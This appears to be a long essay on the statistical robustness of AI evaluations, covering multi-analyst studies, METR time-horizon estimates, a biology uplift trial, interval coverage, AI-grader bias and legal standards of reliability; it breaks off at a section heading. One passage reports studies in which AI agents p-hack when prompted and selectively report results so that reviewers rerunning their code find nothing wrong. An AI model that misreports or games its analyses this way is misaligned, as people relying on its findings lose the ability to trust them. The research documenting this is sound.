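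Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 finance teams the same trading data and six hypotheses. The estimates varied between teams about as much as sampling error would make a single team's estimate vary. Menkveld and colleagues call this variation between teams the *nonstandard error*. If the two errors are equally large and independent, an interval that allows for both is about 40% wider than the one a team would normally report. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, say the project took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years' work, so few people are likely to repeat it.

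Each of these projects used a single dataset, which may have been unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a study led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi, covers a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data for one claim from each study. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, according to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. An estimate outside the tolerance can still support the original claim, so this figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the claims were wrong.

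### AI agents as the analysts

AI agents have made such projects easier to run. Bertran and colleagues gave agents three datasets: the red-card data, a survey of American voters, and a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the estimand, so disagreement could come only from later decisions, such as which other variables to include and how to calculate standard errors. Across four models and almost 5,000 runs, the agents often reached opposite conclusions. On the survey data, estimates ranged from negative to positive even among runs that an AI auditor had approved as methodologically sound.

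When Bertran and colleagues tried to steer the agents, describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, but telling them to look for analyses that supported it had a large one. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the prompt that encouraged p-hacking than under the most sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset, with the largest gap on METR's trial. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the p-hacking prompt and 23% under a neutral one. Excluding those runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This suggests that a developer's expectations are less of a concern for a regulator than its freedom to keep searching for a favourable analysis.

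Agents can also mislead without changing the analysis. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, describes a study in which a prompt that invited confirmation raised support for a hypothesis in the agents' verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agents ran the same statistics but changed which results they reported, so a reviewer who only reran their code would have found nothing wrong.

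Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and six questions modelled on those of Menkveld and colleagues. One question was how fast trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both answers can be right, because fewer shares at a higher price can be worth more money. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. The agents had chosen different estimands, so neither more data nor better statistics could resolve their disagreement.

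On four of the six questions, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned more than three times the typical agent's standard error. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the spread in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues as comparable to that among human teams. But the agents' methods seem to vary less. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, and none used relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had used. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference.

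Agreement among agents is weak evidence that they are right. When Gao and Xiao gave the same questions to 35 agents running OpenAI models, 34 of them chose to count shares, and the spread on the volume question fell from 10.7 percentage points to 1.7. Someone who used only those agents would have seen them almost all agree, even though the question has two defensible answers with opposite signs.

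Reviewing one another's work didn't help the Claude agents converge either. Seeing the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure, but apparently because they copied the reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

### One biology trial, two estimates

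AI evaluations raise the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 77 participants had access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 had access to the internet alone. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a participant was in. The primary outcome, which the team registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks.

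Four participants with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the sequence. The planned test of whether models raised the completion rate gave a p-value of 0.759. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial did not show a benefit, but this result doesn't rule one out, because the interval includes both a large reduction and a more than twofold increase. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given the trial 90% power. With so few completions, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

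Hong and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian multilevel model to the results of all five tasks in the trial. It estimates that AI models multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The apparent change from a negative to a positive result cannot be attributed to Bayesian statistics alone, because the 1.42 applies to a "typical" single task of this kind, while the primary outcome was completing the whole sequence. For the sequence, the same Bayesian model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a 78% probability of some benefit. Both estimates also draw on much more data than the nine completions, since many more participants succeeded at individual tasks.

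The Bayesian estimate supports the claim that models probably gave a modest benefit on a typical task and that a very large benefit is unlikely. This claim depends on treating the five tasks as representative of a wider class, and the team chose the statistical model after seeing the data. A regulator could use the estimate to design the next trial, but should not count it as a pass or fail against a limit agreed beforehand. Neither estimate applies to current models, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

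Exclusions also affected one of the secondary results. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). A team free to choose its analysis after seeing the results could have reported a significant benefit, but the primary analysis specified in the plan used the full group.

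Changing the test mattered less. The original registration named a large-sample test, which the team replaced with an exact test before learning which participants were in which group. On the primary outcome, the large-sample test would have given a p-value of about 0.64 and led to the same conclusion.

### METR's time horizons

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its plot of time horizons against release dates is among the most cited evidence that AI is improving exponentially. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results on about 230 tasks:

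$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta(\log h - \log t).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) tested its own assumptions by re-estimating the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest of any model at about 12 hours, under reasonable alternatives. Fitting different curves gave horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out tasks that anyone could find online reduced the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the human completion times might reduce it by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of this figure. METR had also just fixed a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

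Most of these changes stay within METR's 95% intervals, which often range from half the estimate to double it. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, larger than any choice of analysis.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply.

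In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) independently re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They fitted a flexible curve to test the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for the models. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's plot shows the two as equal steps.

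Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures they used. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals allow for a different selection of tasks but assume the shape of the curve is right. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' underlying ability on METR's scale, the points were almost identical to METR's.

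A Bayesian re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also leaves the past trend largely unchanged. It estimates that horizons double every 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's figure of about 4. But it finds that four trend shapes fit the data equally well and give different forecasts. The average forecast for when horizons reach 125 years is July 2032 if growth is exponential, and December 2029 under one faster-than-exponential shape. Korenblit, a data science student who extended this analysis, found a bend in the trend in early 2024, but only slight evidence for it over a straight line.

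The same re-analysis initially claimed that METR's horizons for 80% success were too long by roughly a factor of ten. Much of the dispute was about which quantity was being estimated. METR had reported a horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Bayesian model gives 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random from those of that length, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate. The post said that METR had estimated the first quantity, but its author withdrew that description after commenters familiar with METR's work objected that METR's method is closer to the second.

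One of the commenters, a statistician who works with METR, had built another Bayesian model using an earlier version of the data. It also defines 80% success in the second way, but its horizons for recent AI models are about twice as long as METR's. The two Bayesian models therefore moved METR's figure in opposite directions. The statistician's best guess is that the difference comes from how they treat tasks for which METR had only estimated, not measured, how long a person takes.

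Changing the estimand can also change the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the reliability that people achieve on tasks of the same length. By that measure, horizons have grown much more steeply than on METR's plot.

### A leaderboard after correction

Sometimes the result depends on whether the analysis corrects for multiple testing. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper that introduces software for comparing models, reanalyses the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8).

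Without the correction, the three p-values are about 0.018, 0.025 and 0.029, so all eight gaps would be significant. Chandrahas used Holm's method, which sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. These three are the largest of the 36, so their multipliers are 3, 2 and 1. The first becomes about 0.053, and the other two cannot be lower. Chandrahas's own calculation, which uses random simulation, gives 0.065 for all three.

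The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which his software also offers, would classify all eight gaps as significant. It limits the expected share of false findings among those announced, while Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding. A reader who wants to know whether one particular model beats another may need neither correction.

Chandrahas also had to treat the models' answers as unrelated, because only their total scores are public. He acknowledges that a question-by-question comparison would probably find fewer doubtful gaps. If the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.3, the bottom of the range that Anthropic reports for frontier models, all eight gaps would remain statistically significant after Holm's correction. The finding is therefore good evidence that the published totals are not enough to rank models with close scores, but much weaker evidence that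 those models are equally good.

### The school of statistics and everything else

None of these projects assigned analysts at random to Bayesian or conventional methods, so the evidence on how much the school of statistics matters is indirect. The table compares the effect of changing the school with the effect of changing something else:

| Data | Conventional result | Bayesian result | Effect of another choice |
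|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Upper limit of 9.5% | Upper limit of 9.2% | Asking about all tasks of this kind, when success on each is all-or-nothing, raises the probability of exceeding the limit from 3.8% to 81% |
| Biology trial, core sequence | p-value of 0.759 | 36% probability of a benefit | Adding the results of individual tasks raises that probability to 78% |
| METR's trend | Horizons double about every 4 months | They double every 4.3 months | A different trend shape moves a forecast by two and a half years |

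The 36% comes from giving each group's completion rate a uniform prior and updating it on the nine completions alone. Like the planned test, it shows no sign of a benefit. Most of the rise to 78% must therefore come from the extra data and the assumptions that connect the five tasks. The comparison for METR's trend is harder to interpret because the Bayesian analyst also changed other parts of the model.

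On this evidence, the estimand, the exclusions and the form of the model usually matter more than the school of statistics, provided the prior is weak or there is plenty of data. With a strong prior and little data, the school can determine the conclusion, as with the developer's prior in the running example. Data on rare dangerous events are sparse, so a regulator has more reason to worry about priors than a journal editor who mostly publishes benchmarks with thousands of questions.

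Banning Bayesian methods would also leave plenty of room for disagreement. In the second part of their study, Gao and Xiao had AI agents list the defensible ways to analyse ten published papers, discard those they judged invalid, and run 1,755 of the rest, all of them conventional tests. The effect was usually in the published direction, but its statistical significance often changed, and for two papers none of the analyses supported the published conclusion. In one of these, 77% of the analyses found an effect in the published direction, but the lowest p-value was 0.12 when the agents used a test based on how the treatment had been randomly assigned. The ten papers are not a random sample, and another set of agents might have judged different analyses valid.

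Specifying the analysis in detail can remove much of this disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around that team's result, and the decisions the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion.

That was only one specification, though, and no list of decisions is likely to be complete. *ForkSCOPE* notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. A protocol for a release decision should therefore also name who will settle unforeseen questions, and require them to do so before they see the results.

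## What would make a method sound beyond reasonable dispute

Whoever settles the unforeseen questions in a protocol will sometimes have to reject an analysis as unsound, and the analyst will want to know by what standard. Five standards are plausible:

1. Somebody has proved that the method is valid under stated assumptions.
2. In realistic simulations, the method goes wrong no more often than it should.
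3. Experts generally accept it.
4. Rival methods reach the same conclusion from the same data.
5. The claim it supports has survived a test that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false.

The fifth comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls such a test *severe*.

### Thirty right answers out of thirty

Suppose a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly. The textbook formula gives a standard error of zero, as it would if all 30 answers were wrong, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. This implies that the model would never miss a question of this kind, even though a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score on 21% of such tests.

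The *exact* interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains every accuracy that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. After a perfect score, its lower end is the accuracy $\theta$ at which a perfect score would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$\theta^{30} = 0.025, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = 0.025^{1/30} \approx 0.884.$$

The interval therefore runs from 88.4% to 100%. The calculation uses 2.5% because a two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends. In the running example, the two-sided exact interval for 30 failures reaches 11.6%, above the agreed limit of 10%, while the one-sided limit given earlier was 9.5%. Both are correct at the 95% level, so a protocol that asks only for "95% confidence" doesn't determine whether the result meets the 10% limit.

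The textbook formula meets two of the five standards on paper, because many evaluators use it and it rests on the central limit theorem, under which averages of independent results approach a bell curve as the sample grows. But the theorem guarantees nothing about a sample of 30. The exact interval is proven to capture the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is and however small the sample, provided that the answers are independent and each is equally likely to be right. So the first standard should also require that the proof's assumptions fit the evaluation.

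A valid method can still be uninformative. For example, an interval from 0% to 100% always contains a model's true accuracy. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two groups, can be nearly as uninformative when data are scarce. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports simulations in which the test's intervals for the ratio of two models' odds of success were infinitely wide in 43.5% of cases with 3 questions and 6.5% with 30.

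### Counting how often intervals miss

The *coverage* of an interval is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova measured coverage by simulating tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals had a coverage of 92.5%. Credible intervals based on a uniform prior and intervals from a formula that Wilson published in 1927 stayed close to 95% even on much smaller tests. The exact interval was usually wider than necessary.

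The textbook formula's 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies. The formula does worst near 0% and 100%, which are the regions that matter for rare dangers and for strong models. If the true accuracy is 95% and the test has 30 questions, the textbook interval contains the true accuracy only 78% of the time, compared with 94% for Wilson's interval and 98% for the exact interval.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups. On small tests, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage, while the ordinary standard error and Miller's clustered version did not. When two models answered the same questions, every non-Bayesian method they tried fell far short of the right coverage on small samples.

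The design of these simulations favoured the Bayesian methods. In the main experiments, the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior, which guarantees that a correctly computed 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiments with accuracies from other distributions, and with fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior did not match, the credible intervals for a single model tended to be too wide on small tests, which is safer than being too narrow, and their coverage was generally no worse than the textbook formula's. The case for the Bayesian methods is therefore fairly strong for a single accuracy, but weaker for grouped questions, because the repeat experiments still generated the groups from the kind of model that the Bayesian analysis assumed.

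Arawjo ran a broader comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, the software package mentioned in the first section. Some of the data were artificial, with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. The rest were small samples from real benchmark results, with the average over the full benchmark standing in for the truth. For the pass rate of a single model on tests of up to 100 questions, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals was:

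| Method | Average, artificial data | Worst case, artificial data | Average, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 83% | 17% | 91% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 83% | 17% | 91% |
| Wilson | 95% | 91% | 96% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 96% | 89% | 96% |
| Exact | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The *bootstrap* draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. It can fail on small tests, although many researchers consider it safe because it doesn't assume a bell curve. After 30 right answers out of 30, every new sample is also perfect, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too. When Arawjo compared two models on the same right-or-wrong questions, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even with 100 questions. The smooth bootstrap performed acceptably on continuous and rubric scores, though its intervals became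 too wide as the samples grew. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for any test with fewer than 100 items.

Simulations don't settle whether to judge a method by its average or its worst-case coverage. For comparing two models on right-or-wrong questions, the method with the narrowest well-calibrated intervals had an average coverage of 96%, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst scenario. Arawjo rejected it in favour of an interval by Bonett and Price, whose coverage never fell below 90%. A regulator should make the same choice, because the model under review may be close to the worst case, and a good average over other models wouldn't help then.

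More cautious methods can fail to detect real differences when there are few questions, though. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts on random sets of 20 questions, which makes 28 pairwise comparisons. Even after a correction for the number of comparisons, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of the sets. With the recommended intervals, this happened in only 0.6% of the sets, but those intervals ruled out the worst prompt just 3% of the time, compared with 97% when there were 80 questions.

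#### A Bayesian method that got worse with more data

Bowyer and colleagues recommend their own Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions. Arawjo found that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. On smaller tests, its worst-case coverage was 89%, compared with 92% for Bonett and Price's interval, which is also much faster to compute.

More data should not make a Bayesian analysis worse, so the computation is probably the cause. The method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the data. As the data accumulate, fewer candidates fit, and the result comes to depend on a handful of them. If that is right, the statistical model is fine but the approximation fails. Reviewers who approve a method by name would miss this, because two programs can implement the same model and only one may work.

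Arawjo calls a Bayesian version of evalstats an exciting prospect but stays with a frequentist framing, which judges methods by their error rates over repeated use. The reasons given are practical and don't amount to a claim that Bayesian methods are unsound. Priors can be hard for users to construct, some Bayesian intervals were too wide, many Bayesian methods need more computation, and much of the audience expects p-values. The package still uses a Bayesian interval for differences in rubric scores, where it performed best. For a single pass rate, the Jeffreys interval did slightly better overall than Wilson's on the artificial data, but Arawjo chose Wilson's for consistency.

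### A false finding from graders that agreed with people

The second hard example concerns evaluations in which AI models grade the answers. Trained people had already scored 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Arawjo had six AI models from different companies grade the same essays, then averaged their grades. An imagined researcher checks this panel against the human scores for 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. The agreement between the two is 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Reassured, the researcher tests the AI grades for differences between topics and gets a p-value of 0.00019. Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly.

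The human scores for all 860 essays do not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The panel had graded essays about being busy 0.15 points too high on average and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. A measure of agreement mainly reflects whether the panel and the human graders tell good essays from bad ones. A small bias that affects one topic more than another barely changes it, but with around 200 essays per topic, such a bias is enough to produce a tiny p-value.

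Higher agreement doesn't necessarily help. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so its bias stands out more.

#### How the correction works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels without assuming anything about the quality of the machine. Suppose an AI grader marks 1,100 answers and people also mark a random 100 of them:

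1. On the 1,000 answers that only the AI marked, it passes 80%.
2. On the 100 answers that both marked, the AI passes 82 and the people pass 75, so the AI is 7 points too generous.
3. Subtracting the 7 points from the 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 73%.
4. The standard error combines the uncertainty in both parts. If the AI wrongly passed eight of the 100 answers and wrongly failed one, it is 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 67% to 79%.

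The human marks alone would give 75% plus or minus 8.5 points. The AI's marks alone would give 80% plus or minus 2.5 points, a narrow interval that excludes both other estimates. The corrected figure is below 75% because the AI passed a larger share of the 100 answers than of the other 1,000, which suggests the 100 were slightly easier.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. With $L$ answers that people have marked and $U$ that they have not, the estimate is

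$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unmarked}} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{marked}} (Z_j - \lambda g_j),$$

where $Z_j$ is the human mark, $g_j$ is the AI's mark, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the AI. The example uses $\lambda = 1$, and $\lambda = 0$ would use the human marks alone. For any fixed weight, the two terms in $g$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the AI is not. When the AI is a poor grader, full weight can make the interval wider than the one from human marks alone, so *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data.

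Arawjo extended the correction to the tests that the imagined researcher used. The p-value for a difference between topics rose from 0.00019 to 0.31, and no pair of topics differed significantly. Over 300 random choices of essays for the human check, the corrected analysis produced a publishable false finding 3.7% of the time, as often as an analysis of the human scores alone would have. Keeping the AI grades makes the results more precise. In the case described, 30 human scores per topic combined with the AI grades were worth about 47 human scores alone.

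A biased grader can also hide a real difference. In a simulation, Arawjo gave an AI grader a preference for long answers and had it compare two versions of a writing assistant, the better of which gave shorter answers. The raw grades put the better version 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale, while the corrected estimate put it 1.43 points ahead, close to the true lead of 1.5. A safety evaluation that relied on raw grades could miss a dangerous change in the same way.

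The correction assumes that the answers marked by humans were chosen at random and were not used to tune the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tests violations of both assumptions using data on house prices. Reusing the predictor's training data produced intervals that missed the true value too often. When the chance that a label was missing depended on its value, every method gave biased estimates, including the analysis of labelled data alone.

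The correction can also have the same problem as the first hard example. If the AI and the people agree on all 30 answers they both mark, the correction treats the AI as a perfect grader, with no uncertainty about its errors. The exact interval would allow for disagreement on up to 11.6% of answers. Arawjo acknowledges that evalstats doesn't protect against this yet and suggests adding a few invented disagreements to the data.

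### Agreement between rival methods

After 30 right answers out of 30, the lower end of the 95% interval is 88.4% by the exact method, 88.6% by Wilson's and 88.8% with a uniform prior, so the choice between schools of statistics matters little here. But all three methods assume that the answers are independent. If the 30 questions were about three passages, and the model gets either everything or nothing right on each passage, the test produced only three independent results, and the lower end of the exact interval drops to 29%.

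The same problem arises with the essays. Two standard tests found differences between the topics, but both used the panel's biased grades, so the second could not check the first. Agreement between methods is reassuring only about the assumptions they don't share. The human scores were a better check than another test would have been, because they came from a different source.

### Severe tests

*Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, a blog post by Mayo based on a conference talk, states the severity requirement in negative form, saying that nobody is entitled to assert a claim if they have made little or no effort to find out whether it is wrong.

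Severity is easy to calculate in the running example, where the model failed all 30 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have succeeded at least once in 30 attempts 95.8% of the time, so the claim that the rate is below 10% has survived a severe test and is strongly supported. That probability falls to 79% for the claim that the rate is below 5%, and to 26% for the claim that it is below 1%, which the 30 failures therefore support very little.

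Each of these numbers is just 1 minus a p-value. Mayo's standard adds something when evaluators apply it to the whole procedure, including the parts the formula leaves out. Suppose a model would succeed 10% of the time for a skilled attacker but only 2% of the time with the evaluators' low-effort prompt. Thirty attempts with that prompt would produce at least one success, and so reveal the danger, only 45% of the time. The exact interval would still meet the other four standards, because its proof holds for the rate under that prompt, its coverage is good, experts accept it, and rival methods agree with it.

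Severity also helps separate harmful searching from harmless searching. Mayo's example of harmless searching is looking through a DNA database for a match with a criminal's sample. The crime is real and the matching procedure is reliable, so searching more profiles makes it easier to find the right person. Her example of harmful searching is "fairness hacking", in which someone tries different personal attributes or definitions of fairness until an AI system appears not to discriminate, which could easily happen even if the system is biased.

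Some statisticians would reject Mayo's standard because severity depends on results that did not occur, which the likelihood principle treats as irrelevant. The standard is therefore not neutral between the statistical schools. It can also be hard to apply. When AI leaderboards were discussed after the talk, nobody offered a figure for how severe they are as tests. The philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that they are not severe, because contestants can tailor their systems to the public test data. Mayo replied that competitions limit the number of entries and base the final ranking on hidden data. The computer scientist Ben Recht, whose own theory predicts that tailoring should be a problem, said that he doesn't see it happening in practice.

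### What statisticians agree on

Kafadar (2021), in *Statistical Significance and Replicability*, notes that the debate over hypothesis tests began well over a century ago. In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) tried to establish what its experts agreed on. It had never before taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, report that more than two dozen experts joined the project and 20 of them met for two days. The experts found both points of agreement and points of intense disagreement fairly easily.

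The resulting statement has six principles. A p-value can indicate how poorly the data fit a stated model. It is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, it does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and by itself it is not a good measure of evidence. Researchers should report every analysis they ran and explain how they chose which to present. Scientific conclusions and policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The statement mentions Bayesian methods and likelihood ratios as alternatives but doesn't rank them, and warns that all the alternatives need further assumptions. The 21 commentaries published with it included "It's not the p-values' fault" and "P-values are not what they're cracked up to be".

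In 2019 the ASA's executive director and two colleagues strained this limited agreement with an editorial that recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant" and the 0.05 threshold. Kafadar, the ASA's president that year, set up a task force, partly because readers might mistake the editorial for official policy. *The ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (Benjamini, De Veaux and colleagues, 2021) defends p-values and significance tests as important tools when used properly, and adds that "thresholds are helpful when actions are required". Mayo welcomed the statement in *Statisticians Rise Up To Defend (error statistical) Hypothesis Testing* (2021), but regretted that the association had needed a task force to explain that its executive director did not speak for it.

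Of the 31 experts whom the ASA thanked in 2016, only Benjamini co-wrote the 2021 reply, so what experts accept may depend on which experts are asked. Still, the 2016 and 2021 statements are compatible on the point that matters most to a regulator. The 2016 statement concedes that practical decisions often have to be yes or no, but objects to basing them on a p-value alone. A release rule that combines a threshold with requirements for elicitation, test quality and full reporting would satisfy both statements. There is no similar agreement on whether the number compared with the threshold should be a p-value, a posterior probability or something else.

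### General acceptance and reliability in court

American courts have long had to decide which expert methods a jury may hear about. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded an early lie-detector test because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Some states still require general acceptance.

General acceptance would be a poor standard for methods in AI evaluation. It would have allowed the false finding about the essays, since published papers routinely run statistical tests on raw AI grades after reporting good agreement with people. It might also have excluded the correction, prediction-powered inference. Arawjo found only ten results for that term in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science society.

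Whether a method is beyond reasonable dispute also depends on which field's opinion counts. In another piece, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo observes that AI companies that show error bars usually draw them one standard error either side of the score. These bars have about 68% coverage, but readers tend to treat two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. If two bars of equal length just touch, the p-value is about 0.16. AI developers evidently accept this practice, but few statisticians would accept the conclusion readers draw from it.

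In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* rule in federal courts. The plaintiffs claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, and part of their evidence was a statistical reanalysis of published studies. The lower courts had excluded the reanalysis, partly because nobody had published or peer-reviewed it. The Court told judges to assess reliability more broadly. They may ask whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it. When the appeals court reconsidered the case, it excluded the evidence again.

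The *Daubert* factors overlap with the first, second, third and fifth standards above, and general acceptance is only one of several factors. *Daubert* therefore suits AI evaluation better than *Frye* does, because a new method can qualify through evidence about its error rate before it is generally accepted. But the factors have no fixed weights, so someone still has to decide how much each one counts. According to the legal blog Schachtman Law, some lawyers and their expert witnesses also change standards to suit themselves, calling statistical significance unimportant until they have a significant result and then presenting that result as conclusive proof of causation.

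### A list of methods, with conditions

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which now governs expert testimony in federal courts, requires both reliable methods and a reliable application of them to the facts of the case. The second requirement matters because a method can be sound for one use and unsound for another. Wilson's interval, which both Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo recommend for small tests, is unsound for the running example. An evaluator who used its one-sided 95% limit would pass a model after 25 failures in a row, compared with 29 by the exact method. A model at the 10% limit fails 25 times in a row 7.2% of the time, which breaks the 5% rule. The interval's coverage is close to 95% on average over many possible success rates, but the regulator cares about one particular rate, and at that rate the method passes models too often.

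A defensible list would therefore pair each method with a question and with the conditions for using it. For small evaluations, it might begin like this:

| Question | Acceptable | Conditions | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the success rate below a safety limit? | Exact one-sided limit, or a posterior with a prior fixed in advance and known error rates | Independent attempts with a constant success rate | Textbook formula, bootstrap |
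| How accurate is the model on a benchmark? | Wilson or exact interval | Independent questions | Textbook formula, bootstrap |
| Which of two models is better on the same questions? | Bonett and Price's interval | Right-or-wrong scores | Bootstrap |
| How accurate is it when questions come in groups? | Multilevel model | Good coverage in simulations with similar groups | Any interval that ignores the groups |
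| What is the average score when an AI grades the answers? | Prediction-powered correction | People mark a random sample that nobody used to tune the grader | Raw AI grades |
| Has the evidence reached the limit yet, checking after each attempt? | E-value | Bet fixed in advance, complete record | Repeated ordinary tests |

The last column is the easiest to defend, because one clear failure is enough to exclude a method from a given use. No reasonable person will argue that 30 right answers prove a model infallible. People can always dispute the second column by questioning whether the conditions hold. The exact limit comes closest to being beyond dispute, but only once everyone agrees that the attempts are independent and that the test could have revealed the danger.

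A method that isn't on the list could qualify if its supporters simulated evaluations like the one in question, including models exactly at the limit, and submitted the results and code before the real test began. The list would also need regular revision. Bowyer and colleagues published their Bayesian method for comparing two models in 2025, and by September 2026 Arawjo had found a sample size at which it deteriorates and a simpler method that does better.

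## How drug regulators and psychology journals decided which analyses to admit

Drug regulators have had conditions for accepting unusual statistical methods since 1998, when the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) adopted its guideline E9. Regulators and drug companies use the ICH to agree on common rules for clinical trials. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), E9 allowed Bayesian methods if the reasons for using them were clear and the conclusions were "sufficiently robust". But E9 didn't define a clear reason or a robust conclusion, and regulators took nearly thirty years to begin specifying them for drugs.

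### From medical devices to drugs

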